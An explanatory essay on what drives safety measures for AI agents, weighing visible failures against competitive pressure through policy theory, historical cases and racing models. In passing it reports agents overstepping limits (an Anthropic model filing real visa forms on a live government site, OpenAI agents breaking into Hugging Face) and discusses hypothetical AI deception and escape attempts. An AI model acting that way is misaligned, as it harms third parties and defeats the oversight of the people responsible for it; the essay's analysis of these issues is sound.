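# What drives safety measures for AI agents: visible failures or competitive pressure

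## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. People give agents jobs such as writing a program, filling in forms or ordering goods, and may leave them to work for hours or days with little supervision. Safety measures for agents, such as permissions, monitoring, reporting duties and laws, are still being developed, and people disagree about what drives that work. Some think visible failures do, because companies or governments respond when something goes badly wrong and the public hears of it. Others think competition delays or weakens safety measures, because a company that spends time and money on safety may lose customers to a rival that does not. A third view is that competition can also encourage safety, since customers may prefer a product they trust.

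The answer matters mainly because it affects when safety measures arrive. If they come only after failures, their timing depends on when the first failures happen, and their strength depends on how bad those failures are. People could learn from a few small, embarrassing accidents without much harm, but if the first failure shut down a power grid, the measures would come too late for the people it hurt. Some people therefore hope for a "warning shot", a limited failure that others take as evidence that a much worse one could follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Those who favour waiting are relying on an early failure being small enough to bear and visible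 enough to prompt a response.

### What an agent needs that a chatbot does not

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish agents from other software in two ways. An agent interacts directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site, whereas a chatbot interacts only with its user. An agent can also work from vague instructions, whereas a conventional program does one specified thing, such as sorting a list. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a stricter test to decide which products to survey. They required autonomy, the ability to break a large goal into smaller ones, direct effects on the outside world, and enough versatility to take on new tasks. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program) on its own and be able to change things on a computer as well as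 read them. Thirty widely used products qualified at the end of 2025.

AI agents can act on the world directly, which changes the safety problem. When a chatbot writes faulty code, a person still has to run it before anything breaks, whereas an agent can run the code itself.

Part of the remedy is to train agents to behave better. Chan and colleagues compare this to teaching people to drive, and point out that road safety also depends on external measures such as traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Safety infrastructure is the general term for these shared technical and institutional means of keeping a technology safe, which also include permissions, monitoring, incident reporting, audits, standards, insurance and law. Agents create at least seven needs for such infrastructure that chatbots hardly create.

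Several other safety measures depend on identity. A website that receives an order needs to know whether a person or an agent sent it, and whose agent it was. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent digitally signs each request, and the website can check the signature against a published key. According to Staufer and colleagues, it was the only one of the thirty products that did so. Six others presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

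Permissions set what an agent may do. An agent that files invoices has to read them but doesn't need to pay them, so a careful company doesn't give it access to the bank account. Engineers call this least privilege. It is the first of ten principles listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and more than a hundred other contributors produced after a conference in Singapore. Someone also has to decide what happens when an agent needs more access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of Salesforce, which has connected its messaging service Slack to a tool called OpenShell so that a team can approve or reject an agent's request for extra permissions.

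Isolation limits the damage when permissions are too loose or an attacker bypasses them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in an isolated environment where, by default, it has no network connection and can edit only the files in its current project. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of isolation for nine of the thirty products.

Logs help trace a failure to the agent that caused it. Suppose three agents pass an order from one to the next and the customer receives the wrong goods. Unless the system logged each step, nobody can tell which agent changed the order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends recording every action, handover and intermediate result, with a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent.

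A means of stopping lets a manager halt an agent at once, for example on noticing that it is emailing the wrong list of clients. It has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent could switch it off. Twenty of the thirty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, although they ran on their own, and some business platforms could stop all agents at once but not individual ones.

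A 2026 case illustrates incident reporting. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, that the department processed none of them, and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Reporting it was largely Anthropic's choice. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

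Finally, someone has to be answerable for the harm an agent causes. An agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot fine it. Chan and colleagues compare a tag on an agent's actions to a licence plate, which ties a car to a driver. If an agent places scam phone calls, a tag on each call could lead investigators to the person who runs it. The tag helps only if the law holds somebody responsible, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the models.

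These measures differ in how much they depend on adoption by others. Chan and colleagues note that a stop control, or a way of undoing an agent's actions, is useful to a company even if no one else has one. An identity scheme is of little use until websites and other agents recognise it, so it needs rivals to act together or a government to make them. Audits fall in between. Any company can hire an auditor, but the result means more to outsiders when every company faces the same standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judge that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

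It is hard to establish how much of this infrastructure exists. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the thirty products and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Some of those companies may have safeguards they do not describe, but customers and regulators could not have known whether they did.

### Adoption and survival

Two separate questions are easy to confuse: why a company or government adopts a safety measure, and why the measure is still in force years later.

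Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer's database and newspapers report it. This is a salient failure, meaning one that becomes widely known soon after it happens or after someone discloses it. The company responds by requiring a person to approve every deletion. Six months later, a rival sells a faster agent that asks for no approvals, customers start to leave, and the company makes approval optional. The failure produced a safety measure and competition later removed it, so an observer's view of which one mattered would depend on when they looked. Losing a measure in this way is called erosion, which includes weakening it, waiving it or not enforcing it.

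Visible failures may explain why safety measures are adopted, while competition explains whether they survive, so evidence for one account need not count against the other. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that competition puts AI companies' voluntary promises under constant pressure, because a company that slows down falls behind those that do not. But competition can also stop a measure from ever being adopted, and a second accident can rescue one that was fading.

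### What would count as evidence

Four facts about a safety measure help to tell the accounts apart.

An accident cannot have caused a rule that was already in force, so one question is whether the measure came before or after the failure. More often, though, a measure is proposed well before it is adopted. Chan and colleagues published their catalogue, which includes identity schemes, incident reports and methods for undoing an agent's actions, in January 2025, well over a year before the agent break-ins of 2026. If a company adopted one of these after a break-in, the failure may explain the timing but not the origin of the idea. Political scientists speak of a policy window when a ready proposal, a recognised problem and political support briefly coincide. The Singapore Consensus states that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how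 to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to avoid them. On that reading, companies lacked a strong enough reason to pay for the fix, and a disaster, a law or a demanding customer might have given them one.

The delay between an accident and a rule also helps show whether the accident led to the rule. If the rule takes effect within weeks, the accident was probably one of its causes, but over eight years other events, such as an election or a second accident, could have contributed. A short delay alone proves little, since a legislature may have been about to pass the bill anyway, and a company can announce a control in a day and then need a year to build it.

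Competitive pressure is the expected loss of money, customers or position to a rival if a company spends time or resources on safety. A law that binds every seller in a market removes most of that pressure, at least between companies under the same law. It is more informative when one company alone adopts a measure that takes substantial time or resources. Either the failure worried the company more than the expected loss did, or the measure brought in enough business to make up for the expense. There is some reason to take the second explanation seriously. The Singapore Consensus identifies doubts about the reliability and security of agents as a barrier to their adoption, so a supplier that can settle those doubts could win customers.

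It takes longest to find out whether the measure lasted. Rules from the 1930s have decades of history to examine, but controls that companies introduced in the autumn of 2026 have only weeks, so for now they can provide evidence about adoption and very little else.

### The accidents nobody remembers

All four tests depend on choosing the right cases, and the argument that visible failures drive safety measures is weakest on this point. People remember the accidents that led to laws and leave equally deadly ones that didn't out of the histories. If five of an industry's hundred serious accidents lead to new laws, a reader fifty years later who knows only those five will conclude that accidents nearly always lead to laws, when only one in twenty did.

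To avoid this selection problem, researchers can start from the accidents, including the forgotten ones, and look at what followed. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries. Under a United Nations plan, governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers compared the change in each country's scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of its disasters in the earlier period, relative to its long-run average.

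They found no general association between disasters and better policy, even after allowing for national income, starting scores and type of hazard. The correlation was very slightly negative. Yet about three quarters of the countries improved, so a historian studying any one of them could easily have found a bad flood followed by better policy and credited the flood, even though countries with fewer floods were improving just as much. About a fifth of the countries went backwards, so we need to explain why policies last as well as why countries adopt them. Similar shocks were also followed by very different results. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, suffered comparably relative to their own past, but Chile's scores rose a lot while Japan's barely changed.

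This evidence is limited because governments rated their own work, and because floods are a familiar hazard with no manufacturer to regulate. The failure of a new technology can usually be traced to a company and a product, so disasters may prompt more change in technology rules than in flood policy. Still, the study puts the burden of proof on those who claim that accidents generally lead to laws, and a handful of famous cases in which an accident preceded a law is not enough to meet it.

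The problem is worse for AI agents because nobody has a nearly complete list of their failures. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports, under-represents minor events and over-represents high-profile ones. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, a specialist collection, had recorded 30 incidents since 2022 when Mawson (2026) reported on it in October in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The same article mentions that OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. Matias and Zhang (2026) estimate in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, so even though one database entry can cover many cases, 30 is plainly a small part of the total.

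A salient failure also changes what people look for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Matias and Zhang report that other developers then quickly found similar incidents of their own that no one had previously discovered or disclosed. A count of incidents by publication date would therefore show a sudden wave of failures, some of which had happened earlier. Mandatory reporting does not yet capture all such incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold.

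Successful precautions are missing from the record too. If a company adopts a measure early, for ordinary commercial reasons, and it works, there is no accident to write about. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are poorly recorded unless somebody has a duty to report them. People study aviation, medicines and nuclear power partly because of their famous accidents. The histories of these fields can show how an accident leads to a rule and what happens to the rule afterwards. Finding out how often this happens would also require counting the accidents that led to no rule and the rules that passed without an accident.

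## How a visible failure can lead to safety rules

For an accident to lead to a safety rule, people have to see it as a sign of a wider problem, someone has to propose a remedy, and those with the power to adopt the remedy have to want to. A 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon, which drew on interviews with people in health and transport policy, describes how these conditions come together. Much of the later research on disasters and policy builds on it.

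### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon pictured policymaking as three mostly independent streams, which Signé (2026) describes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. The problem stream consists of conditions that policymakers have come to see as needing action. The policy stream consists of proposals, the strongest of which are technically sound and easy to carry out. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. A policy window opens when the three streams meet, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

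Suppose an AI agent at a bank sends thousands of payments to the wrong accounts, and customers cannot pay their rent. Legislators who had thought of such errors as a technical matter now see them as a public problem. If an engineering body has already drafted a rule that a person must approve large payments, and the banks do not oppose it, the legislature could pass it within months. Without a draft, legislators would have to start from nothing, and the public might be worrying about something else by the time they had a bill.

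Kingdon therefore gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, people who promote a proposal and look for a chance to attach it to a problem. They may be lobbyists, officials or academics. Their proposal often fits the accident well. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The act phased in double hulls for tankers (AI Impacts, *Examples of Warning Signs*, 2023).

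A safety rule adopted after an accident may have little to do with it, because the rule may have been proposed before the accident happened. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the Iraq war as an example. Some US officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave them an opportunity, although Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks.

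Companies can be policy entrepreneurs too. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can draw attention to some problems over others, present their own products as solutions and pay for lobbying. After an agent fails, its developer may be the organisation best able to propose a rule, and could propose one it already meets.

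Even a good, widely discussed proposal may not become law. Later researchers divided Kingdon's policy window in two. In the agenda window, a proposal becomes linked to a problem. In the decision window, politicians bargain over whether to enact anything, and a party without enough votes can lose no matter how shocking the accident was. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, explains that supporters of a rule try to act while people are still alarmed, whereas opponents try to delay until the debate turns to the rule's cost.

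### What makes a failure focus attention

Kingdon used "focusing event" for a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience that drew attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the definition in a 1997 book so that researchers could measure such events. Under his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

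A salient failure need not meet all of these conditions. If a company discloses a breach three months late, the breach may become famous that day, but insiders have had that time to prepare their explanation. An agent's failure can also be easier to hide than an oil spill, because it may leave traces only in its developer's logs. Developers found some of the break-ins of 2026 only when they went back to look.

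*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed the main issues under discussion in their field. Interest groups then often fought to widen or contain the debate. Birkland spoke of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will attract. Signé's summary of this research adds that an event's effect depends on whether the public already cares, the cause is clear and organised groups are ready to campaign.

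Public attention often doesn't change policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, which dominate the news but seldom lead to policy change, partly because each side promotes its own account of the cause. A new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned from a disaster either, since many such laws only give more money to existing programmes. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research on floods and other disasters which suggests that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that such opportunities arise as people accumulate experience of the same problem.

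Birkland has also become more cautious. The earlier work implied that disasters help people learn about the real problems behind them. In a 2019 conference paper, Birkland called that account "at best, incomplete" and argued that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create policies by themselves. The paper revised a theory without testing it on new data, but its argument is consistent with Nohrstedt and colleagues' result for natural disasters.

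### Conditions for a strong response

Governments usually find it harder to agree with one another than to pass a law at home. Comparing past nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and several epidemics suggests five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a failure:

- An institution already has the expertise to draft a treaty and the standing to bring rival governments together, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did after Chernobyl.
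- The cause is clear, so governments can argue about the remedy instead of about who was to blame.
- The harm crosses borders, which gives several countries a reason to act.
- Governments' political and economic interests favour an agreement, or at least don't stand in its way.
- A workable remedy is available when the failure happens.

A national law can pass without some of these conditions. Three Mile Island led to reforms in the United States but no treaty. The conditions come from a handful of famous cases, so they are subject to the same selection bias as all such histories. They also overlap, since a cheap remedy makes it easier for governments to agree.

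For people who want governments to halt the development of advanced AI, a warning shot must also come early enough to leave time for a response and make a strong impression. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, yet few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, damaged no equipment, but it led to fuel shortages and queues at petrol stations, and the White House became involved.

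The failure should also be sudden and unexpected, because people tend to get used to gradual change. Armies, for example, have gradually given machines more of the fighting, and no single step has caused a worldwide outcry. People also have to believe that AI was to blame. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear at first whether the attackers had used AI.

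Finally, the failure has to cause a backlash against developing more capable AI. It could just as easily increase demand for such AI, just as an army that loses a battle to better drones will probably want better drones itself. After attackers used Anthropic's coding agent in a hacking campaign in 2025, the company argued that the abilities that helped the attackers also made its models crucial for defence.

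Ordinary safety infrastructure depends much less on backlash. A bank that wants to use more agents has good reason to want permissions and logs too, so a failure can lead to safety measures without turning anybody against AI. A failure that wouldn't stop AI development could still change how companies use agents.

### The ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows how much groundwork can be in place before an alarming discovery. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for the next decade. Meanwhile, the United Nations Environment Programme brought governments together, and in March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which set a framework for later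 agreements but did not limit CFCs.

British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica two months later. AI Impacts lists both the convention and the Montreal Protocol as results of the discovery, but the convention came first. The discovery can therefore help explain only the protocol, which countries signed in September 1987 and which did set limits.

All five conditions were largely in place by then. The UN programme could host the talks, and scientists had a chemical explanation of how a specific group of products damaged the ozone layer. Ozone loss threatened people in many countries with skin cancer. DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, expected to profit from substitutes and came to support regulation, which removed a powerful opponent. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing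 and helped persuade the administration to support it. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN programme, negotiated the compromises.

The protocol has also lasted. It began with modest limits that countries could tighten, and they have done so several times since 1990. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a manufacturer could not easily escape the rules by moving abroad. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. The hole made an agreement more urgent, but it is hard to say how much later or weaker the protocol would have been without it.

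### COVID-19

COVID-19 did far more immediate harm, with an estimated 15 to 35 million extra deaths, but led to much less prevention. DeLeo and colleagues found that the pandemic met only part of Birkland's definition. It was rare and plainly harmful, but the harm was spread across the world. It was also not sudden for American policymakers, since Chinese officials had reported the outbreak weeks before the first US case. Health officials also knew about it before most of the public.

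COVID-19 still dominated politics. The researchers counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and COVID-19 raised them far more than SARS, Ebola or influenza did. Congress passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. These laws paid for tests, treatment, wages and loans, but none was meant to prevent the next pandemic.

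That count ended during the emergency, when relief was bound to come first, so the later record is a fairer test. President Biden's administration proposed about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money was dropped from the bill. Countries revised the international health rules in 2024 and adopted a WHO pandemic agreement in 2025. The agreement took more than three years to negotiate, gave the WHO no power to enforce it, did not include the United States and postponed a decision on how to share samples of dangerous viruses.

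In the Covid-19 pandemic, existing institutions and available remedies were evidently not enough. The World Health Organization already existed, and governments knew how to stockpile masks, monitor sewage for viruses and filter the air in buildings. Attribution and politics were the weak points. Scientists still dispute whether the virus spread from animals or leaked from a laboratory, and that dispute became part of the rivalry between the United States and China. Rich countries also bought vaccines for their own people first.

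The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 affected gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more contagious or deadly. A leak from such work was one suspected cause of the pandemic, but the research was still continuing around the world with few restrictions in August 2025, according to the If Anyone Builds It supplement. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how COVID-19 moved the subject from scientists' control into US politics, where President Trump prepared a crackdown. Because this happened so long after the pandemic began, other causes, including a change of president, may have contributed.

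### Arguments against relying on warning shots

Elmore (2025), founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* against hoping for a warning shot, because a disaster will not persuade people who are unprepared to understand it. Elmore imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care wards and decides that the patients would be better off dead. Thousands die. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest.

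Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. A commenter on the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who similarly says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because a near miss harms nobody, one person may see it as a narrow escape and another as a small bug that engineers have fixed.

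The hospital story is invented, so it can illustrate how people might misread a failure but not how often they would. It is most convincing for failures whose cause is hidden. If an agent deletes a company's database and the log lists every command, the owner can see what happened without a theory of AI.

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, draws a gloomier lesson from COVID-19. In early 2021, Soares had advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a rehearsal for AI. Soares argued that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after millions of deaths, when only a few researchers wanted to do it, they would hardly restrain AI companies with enormous sums at stake. Eighteen months later, Soares saw almost no progress. Governments were still paying for research that increased the danger and neglecting measures that might help.

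A warning shot from AI could also lead to the wrong response. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might insist that they must hurry to build better AI for defence.

Readers of Soares's post objected that one case proves little. They pointed to governments' work on the Y2K bug, asteroid tracking and the response to the September 2001 attacks. One added that campaigners often expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform, so it was too soon to call the effort a failure. A defender of Soares answered that advanced AI would require governments to perform better than they ever have. That may be true of a worldwide halt to AI development, but a duty to report incidents would require much less of them.

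Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that the most dangerous systems, superintelligent AIs far more capable than people, would give no warning. A system able to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that people survive would come from a weaker system. People might then blame that system's weaknesses and ask for a more capable one. They would also get used to small escape attempts before one succeeded.

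The argument depends on how AI develops. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that early writers on AI safety expected AI to go quickly from seeming safe to causing a catastrophe. AI has instead advanced unevenly, doing some tasks very well and others badly, so a system might try something harmful well before it could avoid getting caught. For example, an agent could trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money long before it could threaten a country. That would warn people about deception, though they could still disagree about what it implied for more capable systems.

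Governments may also act without a disaster. They agreed on the Outer Space Treaty and the Antarctic Treaty before any major accident, and they understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. Politicians who came to believe that AI threatened their own lives might likewise act before an AI disaster.

### Learning from small failures

Others expect safety to come mainly from using a technology, seeing what breaks and repairing it. They think people learn more from many small failures than from one large one. Engineering organisations can also learn from a large failure, as the Apollo programme did. A fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. Investigators identified a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire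 worse. NASA changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to argue that AI is different. NASA's engineers understood every part of their spacecraft, but nobody can trace an AI model's bad behaviour to the equivalent of a worn wire. A developer can retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare, but may still not know what caused it.

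Not knowing why an agent failed is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to make the model itself safe, but it matters less for the measures that surround the agent. A company whose agent has deleted the wrong files doesn't need to know why it happened to take away the agent's permission to delete anything. That protects the files, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well with its remaining permissions.

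Small failures also fit the finding that policy windows open through accumulated experience. But the lessons accumulate only if someone records them where others can read them, and a company that has fixed its own agent may see no reason to help a rival avoid the same mistake.

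## How competition can weaken safety, and when it can strengthen it

A company that has learned from a failure still has to decide how much to spend on preventing the next one, and its rivals affect that decision. How much a careful company loses to them depends mostly on how strongly the market rewards speed and on who pays when something goes wrong. Economists and AI researchers have studied this with simple mathematical models, which leave out most of what happens inside a company but help show which assumptions the argument about competition depends on.

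### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early paper that many later ones cite, models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

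A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Assume that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same s. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains s·e by winning instead of losing. The expected benefit of cutting safety is therefore ε·s·e/μ. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous by ε, but that matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams have no reason to change their safety when the benefit equals the cost:

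s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(n·e)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1 and enmity (e) = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Each of the five expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI, but it still benefits as much as before from a slightly better score. Two teams with an enmity of only 0.5 choose s = 1, which removes the danger. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because differences in ability then matter more than what a team could gain by skipping tests.

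Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes more risks to stay ahead. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
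|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, lower enmity removes the danger only if the teams don't know how good they are. AI companies probably do know, because they publish test scores and study each other's products. Lower enmity still helps in every column, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams or merging them.

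### Why a larger disaster may not slow the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a company won't necessarily be careful just because a disaster would ruin it too. AGI means AI that can do all the intellectual work people do.

In Tan's model, two players each decide whether to deploy first. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system works and is worth V. Otherwise the system causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

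- for the first player, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the second player, −(1 − π)D

The first player's disaster also harms the second player, so the disaster term is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves πV − I. So a player prefers going first to going second whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, suppose V is 20, I is 10, D is 100, and the system has an 80% chance of working. Going first is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and going second is worth −20. Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second. If D were 1,000, the values would be −194 and −200, so going first would still be better by 6. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the values of V at which a player deploys despite expecting a loss. When D is 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5, and a larger D widens it.

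Tan therefore expects a warning shot to change little by itself. A limited disaster might convince both players that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect their choice. The disaster could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If a player believed that the rival's system had only a 60% chance of working, going second would be worth −40, and the player would deploy even a worthless system to stop the rival from going first.

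Liability has a different effect because only the responsible company pays it. If the first player also had to pay 100 after a disaster, going first would be worth −34 and going second would still be worth −20, so the player would wait. In this example, any liability above 30 would make the player wait. Tan calculates that liability would have to be twice D to prevent every deployment that leaves the two players worse off in total, because each of them loses D.

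No company could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe, and the courts might not survive to enforce payment. Tan suggests that companies deposit money before they deploy a system and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Tan acknowledges that the deposit can match the harm only for disasters that people survive, such as a failure of critical infrastructure.

Under Tan's equations, warning shots could matter more than the conclusion suggests. The size of the disaster cancels out, but the system's chance of working (π) does not. If an accident convinced both players that this chance was 40% instead of 80%, πV would fall from 16 to 8, which is less than the cost of deployment, so neither would want to go first. People would probably learn from a real accident both how much harm a system can do and how unreliable it is.

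### When rivals might also hold back

The size of the disaster cancels out only if the rival would deploy while the first company waits. If the rival might wait too, holding back may prevent the disaster, so its size matters again. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by the research organisation RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes the period before a race, whereas companies already in a race can assume that their rivals will press on.

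Whether they can assume this is partly a matter of trust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, identify five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- Each company expects the others to cooperate.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and its rivals don't.
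- A company gains little by cutting corners while its rivals are careful.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Suppose two companies can each test a new agent thoroughly or skip the tests. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both test and 2 if neither does. If only one tests, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each company does better by skipping whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to test is not enough to make it test too. But if customers or a regulator punish a company that skips tests, the payoff for being the only one to skip might fall from 8 to 5. Testing is then the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test.

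A warning shot could reduce how much the companies need to trust each other. It might convince both that skipping tests leads to accidents that hurt the whole industry, which would lower each company's payoff by 1 whenever at least one of them skips. Testing would then be the better choice for a company if its rival is more than 50% likely to test. But a company that is certain its rival will skip the tests would still skip them too, because it would suffer from the accident whether or not it tested. Tan's result describes companies with that certainty.

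Companies may also restrain themselves because they can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can develop AI at any speed or pause, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. When the risk is low enough, both companies race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a company in the lead will pause to let safety research catch up, even though it cares only about profit. In this model, a warning shot that raised both companies' estimate of the risk could end a race.

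Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress, since a company could build a large lead before its rival responded. They therefore stress openness about unreleased systems, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so news of a close rival can only make them take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies compete for years and can use the same news to check whether a rival is keeping its word. That assumption fits AI companies better, since they release new models several times a year.

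People do not always respond to risk as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind led participants to make unsafe choices, but the results did not support the expected difference between high-risk and low-risk races. The participants had no company to lose, so this is only weak evidence that AI companies would ignore a higher risk.

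### What if the winner doesn't take everything?

Racing is most attractive when the second company gets nothing. In the example from Tan's model, neither company would want to go first if the second could expect even a fifth of the market.

Askell and colleagues doubt that coming first always brings a large advantage. A later company can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer, and some studies have found that latecomers often do better. AI development may also have no end point, so a company that loses the lead this year may regain it the next, although companies competing to stay ahead still have a reason to hurry.

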